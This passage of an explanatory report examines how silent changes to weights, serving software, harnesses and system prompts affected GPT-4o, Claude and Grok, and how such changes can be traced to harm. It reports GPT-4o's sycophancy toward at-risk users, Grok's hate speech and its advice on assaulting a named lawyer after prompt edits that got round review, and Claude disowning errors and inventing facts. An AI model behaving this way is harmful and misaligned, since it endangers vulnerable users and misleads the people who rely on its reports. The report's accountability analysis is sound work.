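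Neither complaint quotes a dated message from the days of the HH rollout and rollback, so the update that OpenAI publicly called a mistake is not the obvious source of the worst replies in either case. This doesn't make the claims weak, since an earlier or later version could also have been defective, but the evidence would have to be about that version.

Both complaints allege that GPT-4o reached the user "without any change in the condition" in which OpenAI made it. This is a standard claim in product liability and means roughly that nobody tampered with the product on the way. For a car, it also implies that engineers can examine the car as it left the factory. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while Carrier and Lines were using it, so the lawyers would have to establish which version they meant. They would struggle to do this until OpenAI hands over its records. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT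 is a service and not a product.

### Separating the possible causes

An earlier checkpoint might be the best evidence that a later one was defective. Both complaints claim that safer designs were feasible. If testers gave Carrier's messages from June to the GPT-4o of 2024, with everything else the same, and it reliably steered her towards help, then OpenAI had already built a safer design. Her lawyers allege that ChatGPT's replies were appropriate throughout 2024 and got worse with later updates. But over the same period she became more distressed and her history with the chatbot grew longer, and either could also have changed the replies.

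The effects of memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation into later ones, are harder to separate from those of the checkpoint. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The April update changed both the weights and when GPT-4o saved memories, so comparing users before and after it would not separate the two effects. Testers would need to run each checkpoint many times with and without the user's memories, because replies vary by chance, and they would need the memories as they stood on the day of the incident. OpenAI has described restoring GG's weights but not removing the memories HH had saved, so those memories may have influenced some replies after HH was withdrawn.

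None of this would establish that the chatbot caused a death. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Raine also told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

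The other two complaints contain similar facts. Carrier had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. In March 2024, before GPT-4o existed, she told ChatGPT that she wanted to die. Lines had bipolar disorder and a past brain injury, and his lawyers cite research finding religious delusions in 15% to 33% of manic episodes.

The size of ChatGPT's audience also supports OpenAI's argument. The company later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so at that rate around 750,000 would have had such conversations in any week, whichever checkpoint was running. Some would have died soon afterwards even if every reply had been faultless. The fact that a death followed an update is therefore very weak evidence, on its own, that the update contributed to it.

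But a bad reply can still harm someone who was already at risk, and the wording probably matters most for such people. The complaints claim that GPT-4o was a "substantial factor", not the only cause. A count of referrals doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out the other replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT also discouraged Raine from telling his family what he intended. A court should read the whole history, as OpenAI argues, alongside a record of which configuration produced each reply.

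### One conversation on the evening of April 27

Suppose a woman in New York talked to ChatGPT from 10 p.m. on Sunday, April 27, until 2 a.m., and was in hospital by morning. She has the text of the conversation, the times and the model name "GPT-4o". Few users can identify the weights behind any of their conversations, but she can use OpenAI's published timeline to work out that hers were almost certainly HH, because the rollout had finished and the rollback hadn't begun.

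She can't establish which system prompt was in use. OpenAI dates the change only to "late Sunday night", presumably San Francisco time. Her conversation ran from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m. in that time zone, so the prompt may have changed during the conversation or after it. If the replies became cooler at midnight her time, she can't tell whether the cause was the new prompt, something she had written or chance. She also doesn't know which saved memories the harness had added to her messages.

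A court could order OpenAI to produce the exact time of the change, both prompts, her stored memories and the staff discussions of HH's sycophancy. It could have experts run her messages on HH and GG, if OpenAI still has both. It could also hear evidence from her doctors and family about the rest of her life, which isn't in any log. With this evidence, a court could decide whether HH was more likely than not a substantial factor in what happened to her, but it couldn't establish what she would have done after a better reply.

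OpenAI could establish the most about the configuration if it logged the checkpoint and prompt for each reply. Its defence in the Raine case relies on the full chat history, so it evidently had the text there, but it hasn't said publicly whether it also keeps the configuration. It could also check whether conversations like hers went wrong more often under HH than under GG, as drug regulators do when they compare products. It would have to use stored conversations, because in early 2025 it wasn't yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress.

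## Claude's quality failures of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o update changed the model's weights without changing its name. Anthropic's Claude models later got worse too, in the late summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic traced both declines to causes outside the weights. A customer who had logged the exact snapshot identifier with every request would have seen the same identifier before, during and after each decline.

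### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so two customers who ask the same model the same question may get answers from different software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this system.

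The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 5, its router began sending about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across machines, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

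On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up text generation then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The last fault was in how the software selects tokens. Before drawing the next token, it keeps only the most likely candidates, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates quickly, accepting some errors among the least likely ones. But a bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token.

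In the pharmacy chatbot case, Robin's model had a 12% chance of giving the overdose at a temperature of 1. If the software discards the correct dose before the draw, the overdose is the only candidate left, so the model is certain to give it. The checkpoint, system prompt and temperature would still be the same as for every customer who got the right answer.

Anthropic had unknowingly masked this bug with a workaround it added in December 2024 for a related problem, in which the most likely token occasionally went missing at a temperature of zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit, so two steps could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the bug in the approximate method. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations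 and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together), so a reply could depend on how many other people were using the server. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could also change the result.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the last rollouts by September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
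| TPU misconfiguration | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Unknown |
| TPU misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Unknown |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26, until September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Unknown |

The misrouting was very uneven across platforms. On Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

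It was also uneven between users, because the routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten messages in an hour when 16% of requests go astray. If every message were routed independently, the expected number of people with at least one bad reply would be

$$1000 \times (1-0.84^{10}) \approx 825$$

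Most of them would get only one or two. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 160 people would get ten bad replies each and the other 840 would get none. The overall share of bad replies is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a small group would insist that the model was broken while everyone else saw no problem.

Even Anthropic's public notices could mislead someone trying to date a problem. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, listed one fault in Sonnet 4 and another in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and described both as resolved. On September 12, Anthropic rolled back the faulty code for Opus 3 and added that the second fault had affected that model too. An Opus 3 user who checked the page on September 10 would have ruled out a fault that was probably still active.

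### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a harness that lets Claude read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. Its version numbers are separate from the model's. Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.1.114 to April 18, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. None of the changes affected customers who called the models through the API.

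One was a deliberate tradeoff of some capability for speed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set reasoning effort to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen to some users. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and on April 7 the company changed it back to high.

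The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recently processed input to avoid processing it again, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. To make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block.

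Suppose a programmer asks Claude to rename a function in ten files and goes to lunch after the sixth. When the programmer returns, Claude can still see which files it changed, but a few turns later it no longer has its reasons for skipping the seventh, and it may well rename the function there too. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Their usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because the shortened history no longer matched the cache. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 in version 2.1.101.

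On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more. Opus 4.6 also received the instruction, although it was written with Opus 4.7 in mind. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one test showed a 3% drop for both models. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

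### Five intervals under one model name

The table follows somebody who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code throughout, kept the default settings and installed updates promptly.

| Interval in 2026 | Default effort | Earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Medium | Kept | No |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium | Discarded every turn | No |
| April 7 to 10 | High | Discarded every turn | No |
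| April 10 to 16 | High | Kept | No |
| April 16 to 20 | High | Kept | Yes |

Four of the five intervals had at least one fault, and the model was "Opus 4.6" in all of them.

Other users had different timelines. The first change didn't affect users who had set the effort to high by hand, and those who never left a session idle for an hour avoided the second. A user who was slow to update presumably still had the caching bug after April 10. Someone who switched to Opus 4.7 on its release day got a new checkpoint and the word limit at the same time, and couldn't have told which had changed the replies. The model name could also be wrong for part of the work. Users quoted by InfoQ (2026) noticed that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs.

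This explains why the complaints looked random when Anthropic put them together. On April 8, someone who worked in long unbroken sessions would have found Claude better than the week before, because the effort was back to high, while a colleague who kept stopping for meetings would have found it as forgetful as ever. Both would have been right, but their reports would have seemed to cancel out. Anthropic said it had trouble at first distinguishing such reports from the normal variation in user feedback.

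Outsiders had the same difficulty dating the decline. On April 12, according to VentureBeat, one account posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark and called this proof that the model was "nerfed". If the retest was only a day or so old, it was run in the only period when none of the three faults was active. A test that sent its questions straight to the API would have missed all three faults on any date. On April 14, Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to the lower default effort, which Anthropic had reversed a week earlier.

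### Why the causes took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 and published its explanation on April 23, about seven weeks after the first change. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using builds for testing new features, and Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the exact public build.

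Using the public build wouldn't have been enough to catch the caching bug, though. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it even harder to reproduce. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of tests had all missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. When engineers later had Anthropic's own models review the code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

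Anthropic's privacy controls hindered the 2025 investigation. To protect users, they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't see many of the failing conversations they needed. Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough to make up for this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the change that caused more requests to be misrouted, but nobody immediately connected the two. A list of that day's changes beside a chart of complaints would at least have shown that change as a possible cause.

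A public changelog is a poor substitute for such a list. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's executives at first attributed the decline to two intentional changes and said the changelog had covered both. But a changelog can describe a change only as the company understands it at the time. On March 26, Anthropic shipped what it believed was a small efficiency improvement, and a changelog entry saying so wouldn't have helped users work out why Claude had become forgetful.

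In one exchange, Anthropic did match a user's complaint to its own records. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, asked users to send feedback identifiers for bad sessions. One user sent five. Cherny read the transcripts and found from Anthropic's records that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting couldn't be to blame. On the turns where Claude had made things up, such as a version number for a payment company's software, it had produced no reasoning.

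Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. Anthropic's April explanation doesn't list it as a cause. The user soon reported similar failures with it switched off, so the suspicion may have been wrong or there may have been more than one cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's account of the episode, describes another change in early March, to how long the cache lasted, so the five intervals are a minimum. But the identifiers let Anthropic rule out one explanation within hours, which weeks of general complaints had not done.

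### The analysis of 6,852 session files

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, and some users examined theirs. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files from four projects, covering January 30 to April 1. Ben Vanik worked on the data and posted the text as benvanik (2026), under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Opus 4.6 itself did much of the counting and wrote the report.

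| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These are better evidence than a count of complaints because they account for usage, and the team made about 80 times as many requests in March as in February. They strongly suggest that Claude Code was behaving differently on these projects, and the team published them more than two weeks before Anthropic explained its faults. The files were also good enough to reconstruct the staged rollout of a change in March, when Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from users. The share of reasoning hidden in the team's sessions rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58.4% on March 8 and 100% by March 12.

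The analysis wrongly treated this rollout as a sign that Anthropic had cut the reasoning itself. Cherny replied that the change affected only what users saw. The rollout also began within a day or two of the move to medium effort, so a decline caused by either would look much the same. The user's local files could show that the reasoning was no longer visible, but not what was happening on Anthropic's servers.

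Anthropic's three changes don't explain the data very well either. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before the default effort changed. The team also estimated that typical reasoning was 67% shorter by late February, based on the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. Cherny attributed this earlier drop to the launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which he dated to February 9. The baseline for reasoning length ended on February 8, so if his date is right, it came from an older model, and part of the "regression" was a difference between two checkpoints. The analysis doesn't break its figures down by model, so readers can't check this.

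The report's author rejected Cherny's explanation and wrote in the same discussion that the shallow reasoning had persisted at maximum effort and with adaptive thinking off. But the team's work had also changed. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then moved in early March to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Claude may read fewer files per edit on some kinds of work than on others, whatever the configuration.

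A script that stopped Claude from quitting early or disowning errors fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. This figure is one of the most striking but probably the weakest, because the team wrote the script in response to that behaviour. The earlier count may be zero only because the script did not yet exist.

### From worse code to harm

Neither of Anthropic's explanations describes anyone being hurt, though users lost time, money and patience. Bad code can do harm later, and Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that beginners would put serious defects into working software without noticing. His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, according to Nolan. She also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet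 4.5. Those figures are too close to show a decline, and they compare different models, not configurations of one model.

The same mechanisms would carry over to more dangerous uses. If Robin's model had worked out the right dose from the girl's weight and the harness had then discarded that reasoning, the model might miscalculate the dose the second time. A strict word limit might lead the model to leave out the advice to call a doctor.

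Harms are much harder to detect than bad code, however. A programmer runs the code, sees it fail and may do this dozens of times a day. The father had no way to test the dose, and serious harms are rare. Suppose Robin normally causes 5 reported overdoses per million conversations, and a serving fault triples the rate to 15 for the conversations it touches. If the fault touches 0.8% of them, the rate for the model as a whole rises only to

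$$0.992 \times 5 + 0.008 \times 15 = 5.08$$

If it touches 16%, the rate rises to 6.6. As a rough rule, a difference between two rates $a$ and $b$ (per million) stands out from chance when each group contains at least $N$ million conversations, where

$$N = \frac{4(a+b)}{(b-a)^2}$$

Telling 5.08 from 5 would take about 6.3 billion conversations before the fault and as many during it. Telling 6.6 from 5 would take about 18 million. But if the company had logged which conversations went to the faulty servers, it could compare 15 with 5 directly and would need only 800,000 conversations in each group. At a share of 0.8%, it would take 100 million conversations in total to collect 800,000 from the faulty servers, far fewer than 6.3 billion.

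A model that gets worse at its job does not necessarily become more dangerous in proportion. Anthropic's safety tests, like its other tests, did not detect the 2025 faults. The tests may not have been sensitive enough, or the model's safety behaviour may have stayed the same while its code got worse.

Complaints are an even less reliable guide. Claude's users were angry about the decline, and Anthropic says the specific examples some of them sent in made the 2026 fixes possible. But users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, and some of those most at risk from it had no reason to report a chatbot that agreed with them. If a family finds the conversation months later and reports it, the company may have already deleted the logs that would identify the configuration.

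## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Anthropic took weeks to find out why Claude had got worse, but when Grok malfunctioned in 2025, xAI had an explanation within days. Three times, that explanation was a change to the text the model received, not to the model itself. Outsiders also had more evidence than with most chatbots, because Grok's account on X, @grok, posts public replies when users tag it, and thousands of people could see them.

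### February and May

In February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's instructions, which included a line telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (VentureBeat, *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had confirmed the line by February 23. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

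He didn't say when the employee had added it. Grok 3 had come out only a week earlier, so the line was probably in use for days at most. Outsiders could check his account because xAI let Grok repeat its instructions to anyone who asked. Futurism's *Get Grokked* reports that the line was gone when its writers looked. But this kind of check shows only the current instructions, and xAI had no public history of its prompts at the time. Two later accounts, by the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, misdate the incident to 2024.

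On Wednesday, May 14, @grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball statistics and streaming services. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement xAI issued late the next day. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's code review. xAI did not name the person but promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

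The start time is slightly unclear. California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 "PST" could mean 3:15 or 4:15 on a clock in San Francisco. xAI gave no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes several hours of strange replies, many of which were later deleted. The deletions removed some of the evidence of how often the bot had gone wrong.

xAI didn't publish the added text either. The only version came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and *New York Times* columnist, posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim instruction. It was to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and reflect it in replies "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the baseball replies. But a chatbot asked to account for its behaviour will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true, as Defector's *Elon Musk's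 Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* points out.

Grok's replies also mentioned such an instruction when nobody had asked about it. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes one such post: "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". These mentions are better evidence because several replies to different people were consistent, although Grok can search X and may have repeated users' theories it found there. An instruction like this probably existed, but its exact wording is uncertain.

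The location of the text is also uncertain. *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (Lee, 2025) relays a user's suggestion that it was in a "Post Analysis" that the harness inserted into the model's input, separately from the main system prompt. If so, someone reading the main prompt that morning would not have found it there.

### Sixteen hours in July

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, so that the public could review every change. A GitHub repository records the date of each saved change, called a commit, and the lines it added or removed.

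On July 6, xAI uploaded a prompt to its GitHub repository that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On July 8, @grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assaulting him. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, Saeedy (2025) used the GitHub logs to establish that xAI removed the July 6 line on the night of July 8. Much of the press coverage connected the line to the posts.

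xAI's own explanation was different. Its statement of July 12, which the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* copies in full, blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the bot's input. The update brought back old code, which added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. It went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and xAI switched @grok off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later. According to xAI, the underlying model hadn't changed and no other Grok service was affected.

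xAI found the harmful lines through ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. It blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they led the bot to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

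| Period (Pacific time) | "Politically incorrect" line in the published prompt | Old instructions added by the code |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 to about 11 p.m. on July 7 | Yes | No |
| About 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3:13 p.m. on July 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3:13 p.m. on July 8 to that night | Yes | Bot switched off |

The old instructions never ran in public without the new line, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have been enough to cause the posts. If the new line went live when xAI uploaded it, it ran for about a day or more before the old instructions were added. Saeedy dates the worst posts to July 8, which suggests the new line wasn't enough by itself. But *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated the change to Monday, July 7, which would leave less than a day to judge the new line's effect on its own.

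xAI's statement doesn't mention the July 6 line. The company may have tested it and found it harmless, and it did bring back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on July 15. It hasn't published the results of its ablations, though, so nobody outside can check.

### What the repository recorded

The published prompts let outsiders test how changes to them affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters used the API to send Grok 41 political questions under prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Without a public history of the prompts, the reporters would have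 had to rely on whatever prompt text users had extracted.

xAI also used the repository to document repairs. In mid-July, users found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about politics. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes, its prompt didn't tell it to. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so looked up what its maker thought. Willison links to the commit in which xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. The date and wording of the fix are public, but the cause was in how the model behaved, so no history of prompts would have revealed it.

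The repository's commit dates don't reliably show when a change reached users. They record when somebody saved the change, and because xAI updated the repository by hand, that may be hours earlier or later. People can also set commit dates to whatever they like. In 2026, Willison turned Anthropic's published prompts into a browsable history by giving each commit a made-up date, which he disclosed. The times in xAI's July statement are more useful for tracing a post because they show when the change was live.

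The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists the prompts xAI had published by November 2025. They covered Grok 4 on X and on Grok's website, Grok 3, the @grok bot and a feature that explains posts. xAI had also published the text it inserts before API customers' requests. The list doesn't include the prompts for Grok's personas, such as a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist instructed to be suspicious of everything. The therapist persona is one of the most serious omissions for tracing harm. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the personas' prompts became public because Grok's website exposed them.

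xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies. Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude apps leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Even a published prompt can differ from the text that the model receives. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes the start of Grok's prompt, which is a template. One sentence is included only if search is on, and others only if the user has memory enabled. To reconstruct a particular input, an investigator would need the template and the value of each such setting for that request.

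The problem was larger in July, when the public repository didn't show all the instructions Grok was receiving. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and couldn't find it. Some of the other old instructions had been public since May 16, including one to be "extremely skeptical", but the repository didn't show that the code was adding them again. Anyone who checked it on July 8 would have seen the "politically incorrect" line and reasonably blamed it, while missing the text that xAI later held responsible.

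Publishing a prompt in a repository doesn't prove that the company uses it. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary law can deal with this, because regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and whistleblower protections would help expose those lies. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate deception, but it doesn't help much with cases like the one in July 2025, when the published prompt was incomplete and xAI apparently didn't know.

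Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This would fix the delays and the forgotten uploads. It would have revealed the July fault only if the automatic copy came from the finished input, after all the other code had added its text. That input includes users' posts and memories, so xAI couldn't publish it in full, but it could log it privately and publish the instructions it contains. Outsiders who regularly sent the bot the same questions might also have noticed a change.

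### After November 2025

When xAI made its promise in May 2025, DiResta warned in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that it might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. xAI was still updating the prompts several months after the July scandal, but in September 2026 its GitHub page dated the last update to November 18, 2025. Six of the company's other eight repositories had changed in August or September 2026.

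Meanwhile, xAI had become part of SpaceX and released new models, including Grok 4.5, which PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* dates to July 2026. The company had much more likely stopped publishing changes to its prompts than left them all alone for ten months, given that it rewrote them several times in July 2025. The reason isn't public.

An abandoned record can be worse than none if people think it is current. In January 2026, the Ars Technica article *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined the safety rules in the repository, which prohibited sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The rules were two months old by then. They may still have been in force, but readers couldn't confirm this from the repository, because it would have looked the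 same if the prompt had changed and nobody had published the change. A dated weekly note that nothing had changed would have let readers tell the difference.

### Who made the change, and who approved it

A history of prompts doesn't contain the facts needed to check the February and May explanations. In February, Babuschkin said an employee had acted alone and meant well. In May, xAI said somebody had evaded review, which many people doubted, partly because Musk had often made claims about South Africa similar to Grok's. Exact, timestamped copies of both prompts would show what the bot received, but not whether a manager had asked for the change. A commit is linked to an account, but that account may belong to whoever uploaded the public copy rather than the person who changed the live system.

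How a prompt changed determines what the company should fix. Suppose Robin's system prompt loses a line telling it to ask for a child's weight, and overdoses follow. The prompt's text and the overdoses would be the same in each of three cases. If an employee deleted the line without permission, the pharmacy chain needs to restrict who can edit the prompt. If a manager approved the deletion, the reviewers missed the danger, and tighter access wouldn't help. If an update restored an old prompt without the line, as in xAI's July account, the chain needs to test the finished input before each release.

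A record of each change should therefore include who wrote it, who approved it and what tests they saw, or state that nobody approved it. The system that deploys the prompt should create this record automatically, because an employee who evades review is unlikely to fill in a form. With such a log, xAI could have supported its account in May by showing an outside auditor that the edit had no recorded approval. It could also have learned from the unapproved change in February. Babuschkin said then that the system was "working as it should" because users had spotted the line, but less than three months later somebody again changed the prompt without permission.

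One reasonable objection is that approval takes time, and xAI needed to act quickly on July 8. A company could allow emergency changes if the log marks them as emergencies and someone reviews them within a day. Another is that names are sensitive. Babuschkin publicly identified a single employee's former employer, which invited people to guess who it was. Staff who expect such treatment may hide their mistakes. The public version of the log could give only a role, such as "engineer" or "head of product", and keep the name for auditors and courts. Recording the approver also makes it harder to put all the blame on a junior employee.

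Approved changes can still cause problems, as Anthropic found with its word limit for Claude Code. Whether someone at xAI tested and approved the July 7 update may matter a good deal to Stancil, who told Saeedy that he was considering legal action. In its statement, xAI described its usual tests at length but didn't say whether this update had gone through them.

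## Detecting silent changes from outside

Outsiders learned what had gone wrong with GPT-4o, Claude and Grok largely because the companies explained it. An investigator who doesn't want to rely on those explanations can send a service the same prompts at regular intervals and check whether the replies change. These checks have become far cheaper since 2023. They can show roughly when a service changed, but very little about what changed.

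### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early attempt is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first draft, which had four tasks, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result that spread widely. The table gives GPT-4's scores from the revised version, which has eight tasks.

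| Task | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | Correct | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code | Runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Questions needing several sources | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
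| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | About 25% | 27.4% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argued that the first draft showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, although many people had taken it as proof that the model had become less capable. In their account, a model gets its capabilities mostly from the long first stage of training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning affects which of them it displays. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", and neither really checked for divisors. On a test made up only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though both are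 equally bad at the task.

The code test had a similar flaw. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's share of correct solutions was 52% in March and 70% in June. It had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

The disagreement about primes isn't fully settled. The revised test includes composite numbers, and the June score of 51% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the numbers were prime. But a March score of 84% is hard to reconcile with a model that nearly always guessed "prime". The discrepancy may arise because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to spot.

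Whether a model lost an ability or stopped using it matters less for tracing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two can affect users in much the same way, and that a change in behaviour can break software built on the model. If Robin gives a child twice the right dose, the child can still be harmed even if a different prompt would have produced the right one.

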